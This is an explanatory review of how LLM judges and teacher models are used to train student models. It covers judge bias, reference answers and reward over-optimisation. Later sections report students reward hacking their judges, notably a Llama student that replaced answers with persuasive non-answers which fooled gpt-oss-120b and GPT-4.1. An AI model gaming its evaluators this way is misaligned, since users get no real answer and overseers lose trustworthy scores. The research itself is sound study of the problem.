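A judge can also learn to favour a model it is not related to. Companies and researchers often train a small, cheap judge on a stronger model's verdicts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Mistral 7B on GPT-4's verdicts and explanations, using data that included GPT-4's own answers. In comparisons between GPT-4 and other models, human annotators preferred GPT-4's answer 62.8% of the time, while the trained judge preferred it about 75% of the time. The true gap may be smaller, because the annotators could declare ties, which the human figure counts against GPT-4, while the judge had to pick a winner.

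A second test used answers that GPT-4 had deliberately made worse, for example by going off topic. The judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts rejected them only 18% of the time with one training dataset and 25% with another. When GPT-3.5 supplied the verdicts, the figures were 27% and 31%. The judge therefore did worse when trained on GPT-4's verdicts, but both versions scored far below chance, so most of the failure has some other cause. On ordinary comparisons, the judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts was slightly more accurate.

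When the reward depends on beating GPT-4's answers, such a judge may bring in its teacher's preferences even if GPT-4 never judges a rollout. Liu, Li and colleagues reduced the bias by adding a smaller model that didn't favour GPT-4. This model helped filter out doubtful verdicts and rewrote explanations that focused on superficial features.

### Do the remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from another model family. Leakage scores are lower between more distantly related models, which supports this approach. When Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B as the training judge, the Llama student kept 62% of its length-controlled gain in the final test, which GPT-4o still judged. With Mistral Large as the training judge, the Mistral student kept 82%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on learning GPT-4o's preferences. The rest may have come from learning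 those preferences or from GPT-4o being a better judge.

Both replacement judges came from the student's model family. That should do little harm in GRPO if the judge favours all the student's rollouts equally. Such favouritism would matter more in a final test against models from other families.

A judge from a different company may still share the teacher's preferences, since models learn from overlapping data and from one another. The Decoder reports on a measure called CAPA, which estimates how much more often two models make the same mistakes than chance would produce. Judges tended to favour models whose errors resembled their own. Researchers could use such a measure to choose a judge that differs from the teacher.

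Using a panel of judges reduces the effect of any one judge's tastes. In the example with the two letters, suppose one of three judges gives the half-point bonus for the teacher's manner and the other two are unbiased. On average, the plain letter wins 46% of the time and the formal one 43%, which restores the right order. If two of the three judges share the bias, the plain letter falls to 42% and the formal one is ahead again. A panel therefore needs judges with different tastes. It also costs more, since three judges at the same price cost about three times as much as one.

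Another approach is to rewrite answers to hide their style from the judge. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B do this while keeping the content the same. Removing stylistic features cut the leakage score between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, but between Llama and Gemini only from 18.8% to 14.6%. They also tested remedies on human-labelled comparisons in which GPT-4 judged students trained on its own data. GPT-4 wrongly chose its own student more often than it wrongly chose the opponent, and paraphrasing didn't narrow this gap, which was 17.8 points before and 18.7 after.

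Rewriting also creates problems for training. If the task is to write a good letter or story, the judge should assess style too, and a rewriting model may fix clumsy sentences that should count against the student. Training would also require an extra model call to rewrite each of the student's rollouts.

Calibration was the most effective remedy that Li and colleagues tried. They estimated the judge's bias from a separate set of comparisons and corrected for it, which cut the gap to 7.3 points. This is useful for testing finished models, but a correction that is the same for all of a student's answers would change nothing within a GRPO group.

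Changing how the judge reaches its verdict gives mixed results. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased judges. Asking for reasoning before the verdict sometimes increased self-preference slightly. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of a benefit once they controlled for question difficulty.

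## How capable must the judge be?

A judge can improve a student without being able to write the better of two answers itself, as long as it picks the better one more often than the worse one. Suppose 30% of a student's letters to the landlord are good, and a judge compares them two at a time. In 42% of pairs, exactly one letter is good. If the judge picks the good one in 70% of those pairs, 38% of all the winners are good, so training on its verdicts improves the student. If it guesses, 30% of the winners are good and the student learns nothing. If it is right only 40% of the time, 26% of the winners are good and training makes the student worse. Similarly, when each letter is compared with a teacher's stored letter, good letters have to beat it more often than bad ones do.

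Choosing the better answer is often easier than writing one because the answers contain points that the judge would not have come up with. For example, a model that would leave the legal deadline out of its own letter may still recognise that a letter that includes it is stronger.

This advantage disappears when judging requires prior knowledge of the answer. If one letter gives the deadline as 14 days and another as 30, a judge that hasn't learned the law can't tell from the text which is right. It may then choose the more fluent letter, and if the wrong letters are usually more fluent, its accuracy falls below 50%.

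### Questions the judge can't answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured this with 160 questions from finance professionals and 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered the questions, and experts marked each answer right or wrong. Five of the models then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The table shows four judges' agreement with the experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

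| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
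| Qwen2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did much worse on questions it had answered wrongly, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. Giving the judges an expert's answer restored most of the agreement, so the main problem was that they didn't know the answer, though those questions may also be harder to judge for other reasons. These judges date from 2024. Newer models could answer more of the questions, but they would have the same problem with harder ones.

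GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16 when it had its own wrong answer as a reference. Something similar can happen when one model is both teacher and judge.

A judge that can solve a problem may still misjudge solutions to it. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that models better at solving problems were also better at judging solutions, and that showing them the correct answer raised judging accuracy to about 95%. Without it, the models chose the wrong solution for 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also worse at solving problems while judging than when they only had to answer.

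Sun and colleagues therefore trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge to solve each problem before comparing the two answers. Half the reward was for its own solution and half for the verdict. The judge's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 72.7%. Rewarding only the verdict closed less than half as much of the gap between solving and judging as rewarding both did.

A letter or a story may have no solution to work out, so the judge has to decide what matters, such as whether a firm tone is better than a friendly one. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, trained some judges on the reasons annotators gave for their preferences and others only on whether the verdict was correct. Those trained on reasons were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate on subjective categories, while the two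 groups were about equally accurate on objective ones. Skill at mathematics may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a model judges letters.

### Showing the judge a strong answer

A strong model's answer can supply some of the knowledge that a judge lacks. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested this with 11 judges on five sets of comparisons labelled by people. Each judge compared two answers, using a third answer, from GPT-4o, only as a guide.

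| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 72.3% |
| Improved instructions | 73.7% |
| Its own answer as a guide | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's answer, with little advice on using it | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's answer, told to pick the more similar answer | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o's answer, with detailed advice on using it | 79.1% |

GPT-4o's answer helped little until the instructions explained how to use it, such as by checking facts against it. The best version scored 5.4 points higher than the improved instructions alone.

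Weak judges benefited most from reference answers. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. GPT-4o, using its own answers as references, improved only from 86.8% to 87.6%. But human-edited references did help the strongest judges on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. A reference seems to help mainly when its author knows something the judge doesn't.

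The best instructions also told judges to discourage content that went beyond the reference. That catches padding, but it could also penalise a student for adding a useful point the teacher left out.

Shi and colleagues then used these judges for training. They first trained two students to copy DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 prompts. Generating those answers cost about $40. Each student then wrote five new answers per prompt, judged all ten pairs itself and was trained with DPO on its best and worst answers. The table gives the results on Arena-Hard and length-controlled AlpacaEval, which compared the students' answers with those of GPT-4 models. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were not used in training, judged these comparisons.

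| Training | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Copying DeepSeek-V3 | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then judging itself, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then judging itself, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then a separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

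The student therefore improved with a judge no more capable than itself, even without a reference. Adding DeepSeek-V3's answers as a guide raised scores by another 2.3 to 5.6 points, making the self-judging student about as good as, or better than, one trained with a specialised reward model. Both students stayed below DeepSeek-V3, which scored 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard.

The reference helped both students considerably with coding and mathematics. It helped the Qwen student less on creative tasks, which fits the idea that a reference mostly supplies knowledge.

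Shi and colleagues also repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. On AlpacaEval, the references added only 1.8 points and the student finished at 44.4, far below the 73.1 it reached with DeepSeek-V3's answers. On Arena-Hard, they added 16.6 points and the student finished at 58.3, almost level with the DeepSeek-V3 version. These uneven results make it hard to say how much the quality of the reference matters.

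### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

A wrong reference can make a judge agree with experts less than it would with no reference. Krumdick and colleagues had people put errors into the experts' answers without changing the style. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average agreement with the experts was 0.69 with a correct expert reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. An answer to an unrelated question did no harm, at 0.50. GPT-4o's own answers, once people had verified them, gave 0.61, so whether a reference was correct mattered more than whether a human wrote it.

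Judges given a wrong reference mostly rejected correct answers for conflicting with it, though some noticed the error and overruled the reference. Such errors are not rare. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 answers that GPT-4 had written as references for MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong result or faulty reasoning.

In training, the effect of a teacher's mistake depends on whether the judge notices it. Suppose the teacher's letter says the landlord has 30 days to return the deposit, when the legal limit is 14. If the judge knows the law, a correct letter can easily beat the teacher's. If the judge trusts the teacher, letters that say 14 days lose and letters that repeat the mistake have a better chance, so the student learns the error.

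An incomplete reference causes a similar problem. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges relying on reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. On 26 answers that the reference labels marked wrong but human annotators considered correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with independently retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. A student trained on reference-only verdicts would rarely earn reward for a mistake but would often lose it for a correct point the teacher hadn't made.

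A reference answer is more likely to mislead the judge when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked judges to find errors in single answers. A reference helped when questions had one right answer. For news summaries, access to the original article made the judge's error reports more accurate, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. The loss could be smaller when a judge chooses between two summaries instead of looking for errors in one.

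A more capable judge doesn't make up for missing source material either. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On a test where guessing scores 0.5, all three scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source text and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. If the tenant's prompt includes the rental agreement, the judge needs it too, because without it even an excellent judge can't check whether the amount requested in the letter is right.

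### Judges facing newer models

As a student improves, the judge has to assess answers unlike those it has seen before. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with judges trained on solutions to hard mathematics problems. Some solutions came from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and others came from newer, stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong solution from the same model, and the judge was scored as correct only if it picked the right one in both orders.

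Judges trained on the weaker models' solutions were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger models' solutions. Retraining on the stronger models' solutions raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. In eight of nine cases, the retrained judges were more accurate on these solutions, the kind they had just trained on, than on the weaker models' solutions, so the stronger models' solutions weren't simply harder to judge.

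Continuing to train the judges on newer solutions also worked, bringing two of the three tested to within a point of full retraining. Judges were also up to 10.2 points less accurate on questions that hadn't appeared in their training.

Singh and colleagues could label new solutions automatically because the problems had known answers. For letters, people or a more capable model would have to supply the labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves a limit on how many of those labels a weak judge can save. Researchers can use a small number of trusted labels to correct the bias in a large number of a judge's verdicts. But if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. If measuring a student's accuracy precisely enough takes 1,000 human labels without the judge, it will take at least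 500 with it, however many verdicts the judge gives. The theorem is about measuring a model, not training it, but it means that checking a student still takes many trusted labels once it has caught up with its judge.

### Larger judges and better students

These experiments mostly measure how accurate a judge is. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used judges of different sizes to train student models to write short stories, then compared the results. All the models came from the Qwen3 family.

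Raychev and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter evaluator on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, where the story with more votes counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. This evaluator served as the gold-standard judge, whose verdicts the experiment treated as the truth. The researchers then used its labels on other pairs of human-written stories to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a verdict directly, while others reasoned first.

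The students had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, a student wrote two stories, the judge compared them in both orders, and the student trained on the result with DPO. The comparison did not include a teacher's answer. The 32B evaluator compared stories from different stages of training and rated each stage using Elo, the rating system used in chess. A stage with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

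When the student had 4 billion parameters, larger direct judges trained better students, even among judges already larger than the student. The student's highest rating was 1,488 with a 4B judge, 1,549 with an 8B judge and 1,719 with a 14B judge. A student rated 1,719 would be expected to win 79% of comparisons against one rated 1,488. Size helped less consistently for judges that reasoned first, and the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one (1,507 against 1,451).

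The reasoning judges agreed with the evaluator more often on human stories at every size, yet the direct judges usually trained better students:

| Student | Judge | Lead of the student trained by the direct judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
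| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct judge did better in seven of eight settings, and in five the interval excludes zero. The intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

Reasoning may not explain the difference. The two groups of judges also learned differently, the direct judges by copying correct verdicts and the reasoning judges through GRPO. The evaluator was a direct judge too, and may have shared some preferences with the smaller direct judges but not with the reasoning judges.

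A small check with another judge, Qwen3-235B, gives some reason to suspect this. It compared the best stages of the two students in two of the settings and preferred the direct judge's student in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to even. That student won 17 of 40 comparisons (43%) with 4B judges and 25 of 40 (63%) with 14B judges, whereas the evaluator's ratings would predict about 69% and 82%. So the direct judges' advantage may be smaller than the ratings suggest, or may not exist in the 4B setting, though no people judged the stories.

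A highly rated student could also have an obvious fault. When student and judge both had 4 billion parameters, the direct judge's student, at its highest-rated stage, began 94% of its stories with the same line. A judge that reads two stories for one prompt can't detect this repetition because it doesn't see the student's stories for other prompts.

### What accuracy on a fixed test predicts

Test accuracy did distinguish trained judges from untrained ones. Training the 4B reasoning judge raised its agreement with the evaluator on human stories from 60% to 83%, and its student's best rating by about 260 points. But by step 460 of training, the student with the trained judge had fallen about 40 points behind the one with the untrained judge. Over the last 140 steps, that student's rating from its own judge had kept rising while its rating from the evaluator fell by about 300 points.

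Smaller differences in a judge's accuracy were a poor predictor of how well it trained a student. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a student. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better student than the final version, which had 82.3%. The extra training had made the final version better at judging human stories, but not at judging the student's.

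Part of the explanation may be that a judge's accuracy doesn't show which mistakes it makes. Suppose one letter in a hundred invents a statute, so about 2% of pairs contain exactly one such letter. A careless judge picks the worse letter in a random 20% of pairs. A gullible judge always prefers the letter with the invented statute, but errs in only 10% of the other pairs. On a fixed test of these letters, the gullible judge scores 88% and the careless one 80%. But a student trained by the gullible judge learns to invent statutes. Once half its letters do so, half of all pairs contain exactly one such letter, and the gullible judge is right only 45% of the time, while the careless judge would still be right 80% of the time.

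The student's ability also affects how long a judge remains useful. With the same 4B reasoning judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B students were still near their best at the end of training, but the 4B student peaked at about step 320 and the 8B student at about step 130. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger students may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though they didn't test this explanation. If they are right, a judge that works well for a small student may need to be replaced for a larger one, or training may need to end earlier.

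A fixed test can therefore rule out a judge that performs close to chance, but it can't reliably choose between two judges whose scores are a few points apart or show when a student has become too capable for its judge to assess. For that, researchers need to compare the judge's verdicts on the student's latest answers with verdicts from people or from a model that had no part in the training.

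## Can the student win without writing better answers?

The student can win without writing better answers because the reward depends only on which answer the judge chooses. A student that trains for long enough may find ways to be chosen that have little to do with quality, which is called reward hacking. It usually shows up as *over-optimisation*, in which the training judge's scores keep rising while those from a separate judge, not used in training, begin to fall.

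Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. When a student trained against one of these smaller models, its score from the six-billion-parameter model first rose and then fell.

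The rise and fall followed a regular curve. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the student and its starting model, which measures how far training has moved it. The student's gain, as judged by the six-billion-parameter model, was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the gain grows early on, and β sets how soon it turns into a loss. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when *d* is 2.7 and falls to zero when *d* reaches 7.4. Using a larger training judge mainly lowered β. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a *d* of 4.5.

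Ordinary random errors in the judge's scores would not make quality fall. Suppose the score for a letter is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Letters that score two points above the mean are then, on average, one point better than the mean. The other point is error, but letters with higher scores are still better on average. For quality to fall, the judge has to give very high scores to some bad letters, and the student has to learn to write letters like them.

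A KL penalty offers little protection. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was no better with the penalty than without it. Raychev and colleagues got their highest-rated student with the weakest penalty they tried. Stopping training when quality peaks would work, but outside such experiments researchers have no gold-standard judge with which to find the peak.

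### Judges that reason and judges that don't

Liu and colleagues used the same design with language models as judges. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict those scores. Direct judges learned only the scores, while reasoning judges first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well, then trained with GRPO, which mostly fixed their malformed output. Three students (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) then trained on the judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.

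The students hacked direct judges of every size. Most students ended with the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept falling. With larger direct judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and started falling later. Liu and colleagues also tried KL penalties with four weights from 0.001 to 0.1 on the Llama student with the 14B judge, and none of them prevented the hacking.

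With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, both scores kept rising. The judges' accuracy on a fixed test doesn't explain the difference. In this table, an agreement of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Students' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.8 | Low |
| Direct, 14B, given criteria written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, trained with GRPO only | 85.1 | Low |
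| Reasoning, 8B, trained with GRPO only | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The 14B judge with criteria had the highest agreement, but its student still hacked it. The 4B judge that had copied the gold standard's reasoning agreed less often than either 14B judge, but its students scored highly. Longer reasoning also helped. Among 8B judges, the one that had learned to reason in 980 tokens gave the best results, followed by the one that used 200 and the one that used about 43. The smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7B, had also copied the gold standard's reasoning, but its students' scores eventually fell as well, though less steeply.

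### What the high-scoring students had learned

The gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama student trained by the 4B reasoning judge and found that the scores had jumped because the student had stopped doing what users asked. Instead, it gave a non-answer surrounded by text that led the judge to accept this as the correct response.

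Both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b had instructions to look for manipulative text and mark it down. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times to add rules against manipulation, but the gold standard still gave manipulative answers high scores.

The same text also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a fixed opponent's. On the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, the Llama student scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. The two Qwen students scored lower, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models.

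So a rising gold-standard score did not mean better answers. In the earlier experiments, comparing the two judges' scores could expose the hacking because the gold-standard judge didn't share the training judge's weakness. Here both judges had the same weakness, so the comparison showed no sign of the hacking.

### Does comparing two answers help?

A judge might notice a non-answer when it is shown next to a proper answer. Liu and colleagues tested pairwise judges with Qwen3-8B as the judge and Llama 3.1 8B as the student. Each answer's reward was the share of the student's other rollouts that it beat. The reward didn't depend on a teacher's answers, and GPT-4o was only an opponent for tracking progress. The direct judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. Training took about six times as long as with pointwise scores.

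The outcome was the same as before. The student hacked the direct judge in the ordinary way, and with the reasoning judge it learned to persuade both judges. It also did far better on Arena-Hard-V2's hard prompts, which cover subjects such as programming and mathematics:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 8B student, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
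| Llama 8B student, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

These scores include a correction for length and formatting. Without it, the pairwise student scored 99.2 and 97.2, so the correction removed some of the advantage but left the student near the top. GPT-4.1, the judge, rated this student's answers well above its own.

The student's text misled the judge about what the user had wanted, which made the other answer look deficient. This is a problem for a reward based on beating a teacher, because it worked even against strong opponents. The benchmark used Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts, both much stronger than an ordinary 8B model. Liu and colleagues did not train a student against stored teacher answers, but such a student would face the same kind of comparison. A stronger reference makes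 it harder to win by writing a better answer but no harder to win by misleading the judge, so it might even push the student towards persuasion.

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer judges may not be fooled by these answers. But a student trained against a newer judge would be rewarded for exploiting that judge's own weaknesses.

### Why two studies rank reasoning judges differently

Raychev and colleagues found that direct judges usually trained the better students, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. The experiments differ in several ways:

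| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gold standard | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons first | Qwen3-32B trained on Reddit votes, verdict only |
| How reasoning judges learned | Copying the gold standard's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO only |
| Tasks | General instructions | Short stories |
| Verdicts | Mostly scores for single answers | Comparisons of two answers |
| Training of the student | GRPO | DPO on new pairs at each step |
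| Steps covered | Up to 1,200 | About 460 |

Access to the gold standard's reasoning is probably the most important of these. Raychev and colleagues' evaluator produced no reasoning for a judge to copy. They trained one judge on the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B, but it agreed with the evaluator on only 64.7% of human-written stories, compared with 83.2% for a judge trained with GRPO. Their reasoning judges most closely resemble the ones Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO alone. Students hacked both, so the two studies don't conflict on this point.

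That explains the weak results of the reasoning judges but not the strong results of the direct judges, which may come from preferences they shared with the evaluator. Shared preferences could also explain Liu and colleagues' results. In both studies, the judges that ranked higher had learned to reproduce the gold standard's full output, which was reasoning and a score in one study and only a verdict in the other. If a student that scores well with such a close copy also scores well with the original, neither ranking shows which kind of judge trains students that people would prefer.

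The choice of task seems a weaker explanation, because the pointwise student's persuasive text worked best on creative writing. Training time may matter more. Liu and colleagues' students took at least 700 steps to find their strategy, and Raychev and colleagues' ratings stop well before that, although the two studies use different amounts of data per step. No study has yet changed these features one at a time.

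### Collapse in on-policy distillation

Students can also exploit a signal that comes directly from the teacher, such as the token probabilities in on-policy distillation. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a successful run with a collapsed one, both on mathematics. The first pair in the table is a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a teacher of the same size, JustRL. The second is Qwen3-1.7B-Base, taught by Qwen3-4B.

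| Model | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL's student, before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| JustRL's student, after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| JustRL (teacher) | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B's student, before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-4B's student, after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |

The training loss levelled off smoothly in both runs, so it gave no warning. Accuracy even rose a little in the collapsed one.

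Qwen3-4B's rewards were flawed before training began. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained students' answers by the reward each teacher would give them. JustRL's rewards were higher for correct and shorter answers. Qwen3-4B's were highest for overlong, repetitive ones, even though it almost never writes that way itself. This may be because repetition is easy to predict. Once a sentence has appeared several times in a row, a language model gives a high probability to its appearing again. Qwen3-4B's student learned this preference. By the end of training, it separated the answers its teacher rewarded most from those its teacher rewarded least far more sharply than JustRL's student did.

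*Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the same combination in mathematics, where students got worse while their token-by-token agreement with the teacher improved.

Cui and colleagues tried two remedies with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. When they excluded answers that reached the length limit from the update, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about a tenth of the answers still contributed to training. When they started from a student already fine-tuned on example solutions, the collapse never happened and accuracy reached 16.4%, partly because that student was better to begin with. With an 8B teacher, excluding the cut-off answers added only half a point. Both remedies target long and repetitive answers, so they would not stop a student that had found a different weakness.

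The result also matters for using the teacher as a judge, because a model that writes well may still fail to recognise bad writing of a kind it never produces.

### Checks that can reveal the problem

Reading a sample of the student's answers is the easiest check, and it exposed the behaviour that gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 had missed. It works less well when the answers look normal. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small students on school mathematics with judges that weren't given the correct answers. One solution that a 7B judge accepted was right until the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A reader skimming dozens of such solutions could easily miss that. Reading answers one at a time also hides repetition across prompts, such as the opening line that nearly all of one student's stories shared in Raychev and colleagues' experiment.

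An unrelated judge, which Tsai and colleagues name as a next step for their study, can catch habits that only the training judge rewards. But judges often share weaknesses. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had one Qwen3-4B model solve school mathematics problems, judge its own solutions and train on the verdicts. The model had to answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of its solutions that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B went from 48% to 57%, and Gemma 3 12B from 76% to 92%. A panel that required acceptance from all three judges (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

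When the judge had to commit to its own solution before using the student's, its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to about 1%, because it could now accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Telling it to recompute the solution had not been enough. This remedy needs a question with one right answer, so it could check the legal deadline in a letter to a landlord but not whether the letter is persuasive. Zhou's setting is also extreme. A judge can overrate only wrong answers, and when the student could reason in writing and got 84% right before training, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 percentage points.

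People are the natural check on automatic judgments of letters and stories, since people will read them. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares two ways of improving an image generator and includes human checks, one of them with rules fixed in advance. On average, one automatic judge overstated the gap between the methods by 4.5 points relative to human verdicts, and another understated it by 8 points. But that study is about images, and written answers can mislead people too. Zhou points to earlier work in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people who evaluated them. Small samples also limit human checks. With 100 comparisons, a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, which is more than many of the differences researchers want to measure.

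Tasks with checkable answers avoid persuasion altogether, since nothing in the student's wording can make a wrong number right. The table shows what happened to Wang's 1.5B student on new problems after 150 steps with different judges:

| Source of the reward | Solutions the judge accepted | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
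| Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Automatic check of the answer | – | 61% → 65% |

The better judges did less damage, but none produced a lasting gain. Rewarding correct answers raised the student's accuracy by 5.4 points on a larger set of problems, so the student did have room to improve.

Accuracy on the training rollouts rose with most of the judges, but this measure can overstate how much the student improved. In the runs that Wang checked, the rollouts had mostly become less random and so closer to the answer to which the student already assigned the highest probability. The accuracy of that answer had barely changed.

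A test with checkable answers can also miss damage to skills it doesn't measure. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that students trained on judges' rewards changed little in accuracy on sets of factual questions, so unchanged accuracy on such a test is weak evidence about how the student now writes letters. A more relevant test would put the deposit, the dates and the legal deadline in the prompt and have a program check that the letter states them correctly. That would catch a student that had stopped writing letters, but not one that added false legal threats to a correct letter.

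## What are the risks of depending on a teacher model?

A student can pick up a teacher's factual errors, habits, values and blind spots along with its skill. If the teacher's letters give the wrong legal deadline, a student that copies them learns that deadline. A student trained only on verdicts learns it only if some of its own letters contain it and the judge prefers them. Either method can leave the student with the teacher's blind spots. If the teacher's letters never mention that the tenant is owed interest, copying them won't teach the student to mention it, and a judge without that knowledge may not reward a letter that does.

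Most research on inherited traits concerns copied text. Direct tests of preference labels and rewards are rarer.

### Traits that pass through copied text

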